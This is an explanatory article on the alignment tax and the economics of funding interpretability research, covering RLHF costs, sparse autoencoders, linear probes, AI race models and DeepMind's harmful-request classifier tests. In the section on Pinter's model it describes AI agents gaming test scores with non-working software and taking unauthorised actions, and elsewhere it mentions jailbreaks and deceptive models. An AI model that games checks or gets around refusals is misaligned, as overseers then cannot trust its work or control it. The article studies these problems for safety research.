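# The alignment tax and interpretability: will AI companies pay for research with an uncertain return?

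## What the alignment tax is and what interpretability costs

The alignment tax is the extra money or time a developer spends, and any performance it gives up, to make an AI system safe and aligned rather than merely capable. An aligned system is, roughly, one that reliably tries to do what its developers and users intend. The tax can take the form of engineers' hours, computing power, a later launch, or a product that handles some tasks worse than it otherwise would.

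Interpretability is research that explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal workings. It is part of the alignment tax because the people and computers it uses could be making models more capable instead. Its return is also unusually hard to predict. A team can spend a year studying a model and find a dangerous flaw that nobody had suspected, or find nothing anyone can use. Whether companies will pay for such work depends partly on what kind of cost it is.

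### Where the term came from

The idea of an alignment tax is older than the term. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the alignment problem, argued in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (2017) that a careful project finishes later because it needs extra code and testing and cannot do everything the fastest way. He compared two imaginary projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities about as broad as a person's. Both had the same ideas and similar computing power, but one was careful and the other took every shortcut. He expected the careful one to need at least 50% more time or two more years, whichever was less. He based this on analogies with space probes, secure operating systems and hospital equipment, where he thought strict safety demands usually add at least that much. The estimate is a rule of thumb from other branches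 of engineering, since there was no aligned AGI project to measure.

Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry dates the name to August 2019, when Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, used it in a talk at the Effective Altruism Global conference in San Francisco and credited the idea to Yudkowsky. Christiano meant something somewhat different from Yudkowsky, who measured the tax in months. He described a possible tension between an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and an AI that is competent, and defined the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment".

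Christiano distinguished two ways of dealing with the alignment tax, which LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* summarises. One is to make companies and governments willing to pay the extra cost and to hold a system back until it is aligned. The other is to reduce the cost, either by advancing the kinds of algorithm that are already easy to align or by making existing kinds easier to align. In a comment on *AI alignment landscape*, Christiano's post about the talk, Rohin Shah placed part of AI policy work in the first category, as improving society's ability to pay.

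The alignment tax could be zero, in which case nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system. It could also be so high that aligning a system destroys all of its usefulness, leaving a choice between an unaligned AI and none. LessWrong's summary puts the real tax somewhere between these extremes, probably, and in that range willingness to pay it matters.

### Three taxes and a competitive market

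Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's early work with human feedback, separated the costs more carefully in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a post from around the start of 2023.

A performance tax exists when the aligned model does worse at some capability than the unaligned model it came from. Researchers usually measure it as a drop in benchmark scores. Leike preferred to measure how much more computing power the aligned model needs per answer to match the unaligned model's score, an amount that can be converted into money. If the aligned model must always write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. For a model that needs the best of four answers on a tenth of its tasks, Leike puts the tax at 40%. By his own definition it looks closer to 30%, since the model would have written one of those four answers anyway.

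A development tax covers the effort and expense of aligning the model, including researchers, code, computing power and payments to the people who rate its answers. Leike thought most of this does not depend on the model's size, so aligning a model ten times larger would have taken a similar amount of work. In practice, though, companies put bigger teams on bigger models.

A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time needed to align a raw model well enough to release it. For GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, the steps from collecting prompts to final human evaluation took about nine months. By the time Leike wrote, his team could produce "a pretty good model" within three months because it could reuse data and code. He expected that saving to end once models do work that people struggle to evaluate, because developers would then have to build a new pipeline.

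All three taxes discourage a company even when it has no competitors. Customers value a weaker model less, high development costs deter investment, and each day of delay loses revenue from customers who would have paid for the unaligned version. Competition makes the performance tax much worse, because customers who care about the affected capability can switch to a rival's equally capable but less aligned model. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive, particularly for models that software developers rent through a programming interface, where they can easily switch suppliers. His example was DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with tighter safety restrictions than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was used less than either. He added that this was only a correlation, since the products differed in other ways.

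A company might accept a much larger performance tax on a model it doesn't sell. Suppose it uses AI systems to do its alignment research, and that with unaligned systems this work would cost 1% as much as developing the next model. A performance tax of 1,000% on those systems would raise the cost to 11%, which the company might well accept. Delay would still be a problem, because if alignment research fell behind capabilities, the only option left would be to slow everything down.

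AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* makes almost the same distinctions, between performance, cost and date, and its example shows that a proposal can do well on one and worse on another. It rates training a state-of-the-art AI to have human values as very competitive on performance and fairly competitive on cost, but probably slower to get working than other proposals.

### The InstructGPT result

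The best-known measurement of a performance tax comes from InstructGPT, the model behind Leike's examples. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-3 in three steps. First, contractors wrote examples of good answers, which the model learned to imitate. Contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict their rankings. Finally, the researchers trained the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

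Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a GPT-3 model of the same size about 85% of the time. But scores fell on several public benchmarks: SQuAD and DROP (reading comprehension), HellaSwag (commonsense passage completion), and a French-to-English translation set. "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" calls this an alignment tax and raises the concern that it would give people a reason to use the unaligned model.

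Their remedy was to combine the updates that raised the reward with updates that made ordinary text from the model's original training more probable. This recovered most of the lost performance without making contractors like the answers less. The resulting model beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still trailed it on DROP, the second version of SQuAD and translation. A more obvious remedy, a stronger penalty for drifting away from the starting model, worked less well. It lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored performance on DROP or SQuAD.

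Computing power was a small part of the cost of developing InstructGPT. The imitation step took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and the reinforcement step 60, together under 2% of the 3,640 used for the original training of GPT-3. (One petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations a second for a day.) Leike's later and admittedly rough guess was that the whole development cost of InstructGPT was 5–20% of GPT-3's. If both figures are about right, most of the development tax paid for people's work.

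The alignment tax also seems to depend on model size. A few months earlier, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) had tested the simplest alignment method available, which was to put 14 example conversations (about 4,600 words) in front of every request. Small models did worse on language and coding tests with this prompt, presumably because they handled its length poorly. Large ones, up to 52 billion parameters, did about as well with the prompt as without it.

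Later work has reduced the loss from training but not eliminated it. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained a model of 3 billion parameters and found that as the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation kept falling, while commonsense scores rose and then fell. Among the standard remedies they compared, a simple one gave nearly the best trade-off between reward and these abilities. It averages the model's parameters before RLHF, θ₀, and after it, θ, as (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ, where α between 0 and 1 sets how much of the alignment training to keep. Averaging beat mixing in old training data on two of three groups of benchmarks, although it used no extra data. They attribute this to the old data covering too little, since even a replay set four times the size of the alignment data was only about 0.03% of the model's original training data. Every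 remedy that did not use old data reduced the tax only by giving up some reward. Their models were small, and if the pattern that Askell and colleagues saw with prompts also holds for training, frontier models may lose less.

The problem returned with reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes much of the damage to training on safety examples that don't read like the model's own writing, which disturbs its reasoning. Bringing the examples closer to the model's style raised average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% compared with ordinary safety training on one dataset. Safety training had already damaged the comparison model, so this figure shows how much the change helped but not how much of the tax remains. The paper also found that as few as ten examples were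 enough to make the model refuse harmful requests, which suggests that some of the tax came from training on far more safety data than necessary.

The alignment tax on usefulness to customers was negative from the start. Contractors preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Safety work that also benefits the company in the short run is called an alignment windfall, and RLHF is the standard example. Companies adopted RLHF because it made a better product, so its adoption is weak evidence about whether they would pay for safety work that doesn't improve the product.

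### How interpretability works

Developers design the process that trains a model, but they do not design what the model learns and mostly do not know what it has learned. The web page for Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, which collects the company's interpretability research, opens with the remark that nobody really knows how large language models work internally.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, it computes a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, for that token. Anyone who has the model's parameters can record all the activations, but they are hard to interpret because they come without labels.

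Early researchers hoped that each neuron, a single number in the model, would stand for one thing. That failed because one neuron typically responds to several unrelated things, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) explain in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Many researchers now look instead for features, which are patterns across many neurons that each correspond to something a person might name, such as French text or a bug in code.

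A sparse autoencoder is a tool for finding features. It is an auxiliary network that takes a list of activations x and computes a much longer list f, with an entry for each candidate feature. From f it then tries to rebuild the original, giving an approximation x̂. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

where the first term penalises bad reconstruction and the second penalises using many features at once. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a rougher copy. Researchers then read the passages that activate a feature most strongly, guess at its meaning, and test the guess, for instance by turning the feature up and seeing whether the model's output changes as expected. The last step is easy to skip, and a feature with a plausible name may still play no part in the behaviour under study. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still called sparse autoencoders a valuable tool in June of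 that year.

With a linear probe, the researcher first chooses a property, such as harmful intent, and collects examples with and without it. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum into a probability that the property is present. A probe is quick to train and takes very little compute to run. Sharkey and colleagues warn that probes pick up correlations and need carefully chosen data. If all the harmful examples happen to mention weapons, the probe may have learned to detect weapons rather than harmful intent.

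Most safety testing does neither and instead examines the model's outputs, which include its answers, its actions, and its chain of thought (the written reasoning it produces before answering). This needs no special access and works on any model, but it can miss the reason for a correct answer. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that recognised fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them up. Such a model scores well on photos of caught fish but does worse on fish in water. They also describe a small network that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) by using a Fourier transform, a method based on waves. Researchers could not have worked this out from the network's answers alone and understood it only after taking the network apart.

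### What it costs and what it might return

The scarcest input is probably people. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, estimates that 100 to 200 full-time-equivalent researchers across the whole field work on taking models apart in this way. Many of them could be improving models directly, so their employers give up that work as well as paying their salaries.

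Interpretability also requires computing power and storage. A model with 64 layers, each 8,192 numbers wide, is about the shape of the 52-billion-parameter model that Askell and colleagues used. At two bytes per number, saving the activations of one layer over a billion tokens takes about 16 terabytes. Saving every layer takes about a petabyte, though the text would fit on a memory stick. A team can instead recompute activations whenever it needs them, but that uses more processor time. The team also has to repeat the work for each new model, because a sparse autoencoder trained on one model's activations does not simply carry over to its successor.

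A release may have to wait while researchers finish examining the model or engineers fix the problems they found. Interpretability intrudes most when it limits the design of the model itself. Sharkey and colleagues describe a separate line of work on models built to be interpretable, from small decision trees to language models with specially readable parts. A company taking this approach would give up some freedom to build whatever performs best, and OpenAI's researchers have since put figures on that loss.

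Against all this stand several possible returns:

- Researchers may catch a failure before release that tests of the outputs missed, or monitor for it afterwards.
- Engineers may use what they learn to train better models or to control them more precisely, and customers in medicine or finance may trust a system they could not otherwise use.
- After an accident, a company may be able to explain what went wrong instead of guessing.
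- Where the law demands reasons for a decision, as in lending, interpretability may help to supply them.
- Published methods add to what everyone knows about neural networks, rivals included.

A company collects most of the gain from a better product but little of the gain from knowledge that its rivals can read for free. The economic argument that companies will spend too little on interpretability research starts from this difference. None of these gains is assured, either. Sharkey and colleagues, many of them professional interpretability researchers, wrote in 2025 that the field still had considerable progress to make on most of its goals.

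In Leike's terms, interpretability is mainly a development tax, because studying a finished model doesn't change the product customers use. Interpretability also becomes a time-to-deployment tax if the company delays the release until the results are in, and a performance tax if the company has to build the model differently so that people can understand it.

Running the tools on live traffic falls in between, and the amount of computation it adds depends heavily on the tool. On the 52-billion-parameter model above, a linear probe on one layer adds about 8,000 multiplications per token to roughly 52 billion, a negligible increase. A sparse autoencoder with 262,144 features on the same layer adds about 4%. Putting one on every layer would more than triple the computation for each token, far beyond the 10% that Leike thought could be enough to lose a company its customers.

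## Why a profit-seeking lab would spend too little: the economic models

Companies often pay for expensive research with uncertain results, so cost and uncertainty alone don't explain why a lab would neglect interpretability. The economic explanation is the difference between the private return on research, which is the gain to the company that pays for it, and the social return, which is the gain to everyone, including that company. A profit-seeking lab compares its costs with the private return only, so if the social return is much larger, it will turn down some research that would have been worth the money to society.

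### Four steps in the argument

The argument starts with externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people outside a transaction and aren't reflected in the price. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) lists market failures among the four main kinds of obstacle to managing AI risk. One of its examples is an AI system that people use to make intimate images of someone without consent. The victim suffers psychological and social harm that the product's price doesn't reflect. According to the report, the incentive to invest in safety is even weaker when harms are spread thinly, arrive late or are hard to trace to their source.

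Legal liability could make the developer bear some of these costs. But Bengio and colleagues find it unclear whether existing law suits general-purpose AI, since the company that trained a model shares responsibility with users and the companies that built applications on it. They also note that the poor state of interpretability makes liability harder to assign. By paying for interpretability research, a developer might therefore make its own failures easier to prove in court. The same research could also clear a developer wrongly blamed for harm, so the net effect could be to strengthen or weaken its incentive to fund the work.

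*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies the usual case for public research grants to AI safety. Economists consistently find that intangible assets, such as algorithms, benefit other firms more often than other assets do. Safety research produces mostly intangible assets, and much of its cost is fixed and upfront, so rivals who read a published result avoid most of that cost. A lab could keep its findings secret, but then other labs would have to repeat the work or do without it. The argument is strongest for exploratory research, which interpretability still mostly is, and weaker for refinements of a method that a company already uses in its products.

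Third, a lab that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious competitor. Bengio and colleagues report limited evidence on how well the safety measures that leading developers have voluntarily adopted work in the long term.

Finally, the research may fail. This risk lowers the expected return to the lab and to society in the same proportion, so it doesn't create the gap between them. But it can push an already small private return below the cost of the research.

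### An invented example

Suppose a lab is considering a $10m interpretability programme that has a 20% chance of producing a method that works. A working method would cut the chance of a $20bn accident from 3% to 2%, which is worth $200m to society (1% of $20bn). The expected social return is therefore $40m (20% of $200m), four times the cost.

Now suppose the lab would bear 10% of the cost of an accident, through lost sales, lawsuits and damage to its reputation. A working method is then worth $20m to the lab and the expected private return is $4m. A lab interested only in profit declines, because it would lose $6m on average. It would break even if it bore 25% of the harm:

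0.2 × 1% × $20bn × 25% = $10m

The break-even share also depends on the other steps in the argument. If the programme also delayed a launch and cost the lab $5m in profit, the lab would have to bear 37.5% of the harm to break even. A working method might instead improve the product. If the lab bore 10% of the harm, a success would have to bring in another $30m of profit for it to break even, and rivals who copied a published method could soon compete that profit away.

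Uncertainty alone does not rule out funding. Suppose a $1m pilot would reveal whether the method works. The lab runs the pilot and pays for the full programme only if the result is good, which happens 20% of the time. The expected private value is now positive:

0.2 × ($20m − $10m) − $1m = $1m

The lab still bears only 10% of the harm, but it no longer pays $10m for a method that fails. The pilot lowers the break-even share from 25% to 7.5%. The pilot can't help a lab that bears less than 5%, because even a certain success would be worth less to that lab than the $10m the programme costs.

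The pilot also has to be reliable. If it recognises every working method but also passes one in eight of those that don't work, its expected value to the lab falls to zero. This is a difficulty for interpretability, because a probe can score well in a small trial by picking up a coincidence in the data. A real lab would have the most trouble estimating the one-percentage-point reduction in risk, and it can't do the calculation without some estimate.

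### Racing to be first

The example leaves out how rivals respond. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of a race to develop the first powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

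A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Consider first the case in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally safe rival is worth s × e to the team. Against this, the team's own AI becomes more dangerous by ε, which matters only if the team wins, and that happens one time in n. The gain and the loss balance when s × e/μ = 1/n, so each team chooses

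s = μ/(en)

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows its own capability and when every team knows everyone's. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ = 1:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
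|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity raises the risk, and in these cases more teams do too. But when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can reduce the risk, because a weak team is then less likely to win. More surprisingly, information can also raise the risk, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that knows its rival is close behind has a reason to cut safety to stay ahead.

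*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental support for this behaviour. Participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and participants also responded to what their opponent had just done. But they were playing a simplified game, and companies have lawyers, boards and reputations that might restrain them.

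This model assumes that each unit of safety reduces progress by one unit. That assumption fits interpretability work that delays a launch, but not work that imposes only a development tax. An interpretability method that helped engineers train better models would raise c instead of lowering the score.

Other race models explain why the prospect of even a very large disaster might not slow anyone down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two players deciding when to deploy AGI, where a catastrophe would hurt both equally whoever caused it. When a player compares deploying now with waiting, the harm from the catastrophe appears on both sides and cancels out. Making the catastrophe worse therefore doesn't deter either player, and it widens the range of conditions in which players deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so.

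This result depends on two strong assumptions: that second place is worth almost nothing, and that waiting does not make a player any safer. Tan notes that Abraham, Kavner and Moon reached a more hopeful result in 2025. In their game, the players choose before the race begins, and mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misalignment is larger than the advantage of being first.

If Tan is even partly right, the 10% share in the invented example is too high. The lab should count only the harm that its own research could prevent. If a rival's model might cause the same accident anyway, part of the lab's loss does not depend on its own research, and that part gives the lab no reason to pay for it.

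*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) comes closest to the question of budgets, because the firms in its model divide limited resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, a larger share of the industry's resources goes to speed. Beyond a critical number, firms race even though they would expect to lose from achieving AGI, because a catastrophe caused by a rival would harm them even if they had dropped out. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. According to *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a University of Chicago article about the paper, it can also make the outcome safer when there are few firms, because they then have room to spend on both speed and safety.

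These economists disagree about what one careful lab can achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that rivals should slow down if one firm can credibly commit to more safety. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that rivals' response depends on how large the prize for commercial leadership is compared with what each lab has whether or not it leads. In the main case, with three labs, rivals do not respond to a small amount of restraint and respond only partly to a large amount.

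Gan also tries to estimate the size of the distortion. In the model, each of the three labs counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds, but it keeps the whole benefit of arriving sooner and a better chance of winning the prize. A lab therefore accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the danger at least 33 times as much as the three labs would require if they decided together. The racing labs take 18 months to get from automated coding to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they take 69 months and the chance is 6%.

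Those figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that the labs in the model would choose the assumed speed. The direction of the effect is therefore more believable than its size.

### A model provider and its customers

Besides racing each other, AI companies sell products, and customers will pay more for a product that causes them less trouble. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, asks how much safety this would lead companies to provide.

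The model has one provider, which trains a language model, and several competing firms that rent it. Travel agencies with a customer-service chatbot are Tsoy's example. The chatbot saves each agency money, but sometimes it gives a customer unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking, and the agency suffers a loss of reputation or a penalty. The provider does not pay for accidents directly. The players move in this order:

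1. The provider chooses how much to invest in safety, n.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for access.
3. Each firm chooses how much safety investment of its own to add, k.
4. The firms decide how much to produce, and their combined output determines prices.

Everyone can foresee the later stages, so Tsoy solves the game from the last stage back to the first.

Investment in safety means collecting examples for safety training. A firm's cost for each unit it produces is

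c = a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the penalty for too little safety training, and β sets how quickly that penalty shrinks as examples accumulate. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, is the transferability of the provider's examples to a firm's own task. If ρ is 0.5, a hundred examples from the provider do as much for a firm as ten of its own. But the provider's examples help every firm at once.

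A firm keeps adding examples until the next one would cost more than it saves. This gives it a target level of safety,

k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

where λ is the firm's cost per example and A measures how much profit it loses when its unit cost rises. The firm buys whatever the provider has not already supplied, so k = k_m − n^ρ, or nothing if the provider has reached the target alone.

Competition raises this target. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals, so part of its gain comes at their expense. If ten firms sell moderately similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), Tsoy's formulas imply that a cut in one firm's costs is worth four times as much to that firm as to the industry as a whole. With β = 1, each firm therefore aims for twice the safety level that would maximise the industry's total profit.

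The firms overinvest in the sense that they spend more than their owners would choose as a group. This does not establish whether they spend more than the public would want. Tsoy's main measure of welfare counts what consumers gain from the products but not the direct harm that accidents do to them.

The provider has the opposite problem. It profits from safety only through the fees it can charge. Suppose it charges subscriptions, which here means a fixed payment on top of the cost of running the model, and suppose the firms are also investing. The provider's examples then save each of the m firms some money, and bargaining gives the provider a fraction φ of the saving. It stops investing at

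n = (mφρλ/λ_p)^(1/(1−ρ))

where λ_p is its own cost per example. To maximise the industry's profit it would have to use the same formula without φ, because the industry as a whole keeps the entire saving. The provider therefore supplies φ^(1/(1−ρ)) of the industry's best amount. With bargaining power φ = 0.5 and transferability ρ = 0.5, this is 0.5², or a quarter.

Suppose there are ten firms and an example costs everyone one unit of money. The provider chooses n = 6.25, a quarter of the 25 that would be best for the industry. (Tsoy's n includes one unit for the safety the model has before any extra training, so the provider's actual spending is slightly less than a quarter of the best amount.) If each firm's target is 8, the provider's 6.25 counts for 2.5 at each firm, so each firm adds 5.5 of its own. With n = 25, the provider's work would count for 5 and each firm would add only 3.

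The chatbots are equally safe either way, but safety costs the industry about 12% more in total because ten firms pay separately for work that the provider could have done once. Tsoy describes this as a collective-action problem, in which the firms would all gain by paying the provider to do more, but each bargains over its own fee.

Tsoy then considers what a regulator could do:

- A minimum standard for the finished product changes nothing if it is below the level the firms would reach anyway. Above that level the firms have to invest more, and the provider invests at least as much as before.
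- A minimum standard for the provider's model makes the provider invest more and lets the firms invest less, without lowering the total. In the ten-firm example, any standard between 6.25 and 25 would also raise the industry's profit.
- Fines for accidents make the penalty b larger, so investment rises and profits fall.
- Subsidies raise investment without cutting profits, but somebody has to finance them. When the firms are investing, only a subsidy to them makes the final products safer. A subsidy to the provider reduces the duplicated work, and the regulator could recover part of the money by taxing the companies that benefit.

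If standards are too strict, the firms may stop using AI or the provider may leave the market. In an earlier model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, with one provider and one firm, weak regulation could reduce safety investment. Tsoy finds no such effect and attributes the difference to the earlier model's simpler cost function and its lack of competition and bargaining.

In this model, moving liability from the firms to the provider would have no effect, because the provider would raise its fees to cover the cost. Adding new liability increases investment if more training can prevent most of the accidents. Otherwise, the extra liability mainly makes the business less profitable, which reduces the incentive to invest in it.

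Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that regulators enforce their rules perfectly. The model also omits interpretability. Safety in it consists of training data, and everyone knows in advance how much another batch will help.

### Paying to check on AI agents

Interpretability is more like inspection than like training data. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements paper, includes spending on inspection in a model of a whole economy. Firms in the model hand computing capacity to AI agents. Each agent gives some weight to the firm's profit and some to a score that the owner doesn't care about, such as how many tests its software passes, even if the software doesn't work. The agent diverts part of the capacity to raising that score. A loss shared across firms becomes more likely as agents across the economy divert more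 capacity, for instance because an agent's unauthorised actions damage other firms' systems.

Market prices restrain the agents to some extent. When they divert more of their work, the supply of useful AI work shrinks, firms need fewer workers alongside it, and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes the remaining useful work more profitable, which gives the agents a reason to return to it. The risk of a common loss weakens this restraint. Such a loss would reduce the firm's profit but not the agent's score, so the more likely it is, the less an agent gains by doing what the owner wants.

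Pinter then lets owners pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to get credit for software that doesn't work. More verification reduces diversion, but if firms keep the same AI capacity, it does not necessarily make people better off. Each owner decides how much to buy based on today's wages, but when all owners buy more, useful production grows, firms compete for workers, and wages rise. Higher wages make useful AI work less profitable, which undoes part of the improvement. Without a risk of a common loss, a small coordinated cut in verification would raise welfare. With that risk, verification also makes the loss less likely, and the total effect can be positive or negative.

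The result is clearer if firms move a little of their spending from AI capacity to verification. They then have less capacity, but the agents use a larger share of it properly, so useful output stays roughly the same and wages do not rise to undo the gain. Diversion falls, the common loss becomes less likely, and welfare improves. Firms have to coordinate the shift, because no single firm is large enough to affect the common risk and none would count that benefit when setting its own budget.

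Pinter estimated the size of these effects without measurements, by asking four language models for plausible values three times each. Their central answers implied that agents would divert between 1% and 7% of capacity and that a common loss would have a 0.1% to 1.3% chance of happening in a year. The risk of that loss added at most 0.13 percentage points to diversion. In two of the 36 scenarios the models supplied, the chances of a common loss were about 68% and 83%. The central answers suggest that the problem is small, but they are language models' guesses about how AI agents would behave.

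### Whether the results carry over to interpretability

The most reassuring part of Tsoy's model, in which firms make up for whatever safety work the provider leaves undone, does not apply to interpretability. Interpretability needs a model's parameters or activations. A firm that rents a closed model through a programming interface has neither, so it mostly can't do the work if the provider doesn't.

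Tsoy's formulas also cover the case where the firms cannot invest. Under subscription fees, with φ and ρ at 0.5 as before and β at 1, the provider invests about 63% of what would be best for the industry if the firms hardly compete. This time the shortfall does make the products less safe. If the firms compete fiercely, the provider may invest more than is best for the industry, because each firm will pay for an advantage over the others even though those advantages cancel out. A lab could therefore have a strong commercial reason to pay for interpretability, provided that the research reduces accidents its customers would otherwise have to pay for.

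The provider in Tsoy's model also knows what its next dollar will buy. An interpretability team usually doesn't know this, so the invented example with a 20% chance of success is a better guide to the decision. The example suggests funding small trials first and expanding the ones that succeed, which a lab might do even if it bears only a modest share of the harm.

Pinter's model is a closer match, although it assumes that verification always works to some degree. An interpretability tool would serve as that verification only if it could detect diversion reliably and the owner then acted on the result. In that case, a lab would do more good by cutting its spending on computing capacity a little to pay for inspection than by adding inspection to an otherwise unchanged budget. But it would have little reason to make the cut unless its rivals did the same.

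Successful safety research might also lead labs to go faster. In one of Gan's calculations, safety research becomes 25% more productive, which is roughly what a good interpretability method might achieve. If labs kept the same pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But they respond by putting more computing power into capabilities, so it falls only to 66%, and about a quarter of the benefit is lost. However, Gan fixes the share of computing power that goes to safety at 5%, so the model can't be used to estimate how much a lab would choose to spend on such research.

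In Gan's model, if every lab immediately published everything it learned about making models more capable, the labs would slow to the pace of the common rule, because none could get ahead. Publishing only safety findings would not change the race. An interpretability result can belong to either category, and a lab may not know which until a rival has used it to build a better model. Fear of giving away an advantage can therefore discourage a lab from publishing even a result that is mainly useful for safety.

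The models also do not favour interpretability over other safety work. A fine, a standard or a larger share of the harm gives a lab a reason to reduce accidents by the cheapest means available. If the lab in the invented example now bears 25% of the harm, the interpretability programme is worth $10m to it and breaks even. If another $10m would buy ordinary testing of the model's outputs, with an 80% chance of cutting the risk by half a percentage point, that testing would be worth $20m to the lab, so the lab would pay for it first. Society would make the same choice, since the testing is worth $80m to it and the interpretability programme $40m. The case for interpretability therefore requires both that labs underspend on safety and that interpretability either finds failures that cheaper methods miss or produces knowledge that is useful well beyond the lab that paid for it.

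## Google DeepMind: an interpretability method tested against cheaper ones

The mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, spent most of 2024 on an interpretability method called sparse autoencoders. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of the field in which researchers try to break a model into understandable parts and show how they interact. The team, led by Neel Nanda, then compared sparse autoencoders with linear probes, which cost far less, on a task that an AI company needs done anyway, and the probes performed better.

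### What the team spent

Much of the work went into Gemma Scope, a collection of sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2, Google's family of small models that anyone can download. To build it, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders at three places in every layer of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models, and at a few layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. The main release contains more than 400 autoencoders, or over 2,000 counting versions that allow different numbers of features to be active at once.

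Training the Gemma Scope sparse autoencoders took over 20% of the computing power that OpenAI used to train GPT-3, or at least 728 petaflop/s-days. This is more than ten times what OpenAI needed to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The team also stored about 20 pebibytes of activations. The activations for 8 billion tokens of text, recorded at a single place in one layer of the 9-billion-parameter model, take up about 100 tebibytes. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than generating them again.

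Google gave all of this away. Lieberum and colleagues hoped that researchers outside industry would use it for safety work, since few of them could afford to train such a collection themselves. Part of the spending was therefore a donation to the rest of the field, and Google's own return doesn't measure the value of that part.

The team found it harder to tell whether the autoencoders were any good. Its main measure was how accurately an autoencoder could rebuild a model's activations with a given number of active features. In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says he learned little in the first half of 2024 because he could not tell from a better score whether the technique had become more useful. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) later showed that the score can mislead. On artificial data whose true features the researchers knew, three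 of the four leading designs they tested found only 7–9% of those features, despite accounting for about 71% of the variation in the activations.

### A test on harmful requests

In the March 2025 post *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if sparse autoencoders would one day help with hard problems, such as spotting a deceptive model, they should already do something useful that simpler tools could not.

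They chose the task of recognising requests from users who want help to do harm. Some of the harmful requests came with a jailbreak, a piece of text meant to get past a model's refusals, for instance by asking it to play a character. Some of the harmless ones quoted a harmful request but asked only how many words it contained. The classifiers learned from 4,046 examples. The hardest test used 3,850 others from different datasets, including jailbreaks and harmless requests that looked harmful, in forms the classifiers had never seen.

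The team expected sparse autoencoders to have an advantage on this last test, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely than a linear probe to pick up accidental patterns in its training data.

The linear probe was almost perfect. Its AUROC, the probability that it gives a random harmful request a higher score than a random harmless one, was 1.0 on the training and validation examples and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. The best single feature could not fit the training examples. A classifier with about 20 features fit them and worked on new examples of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

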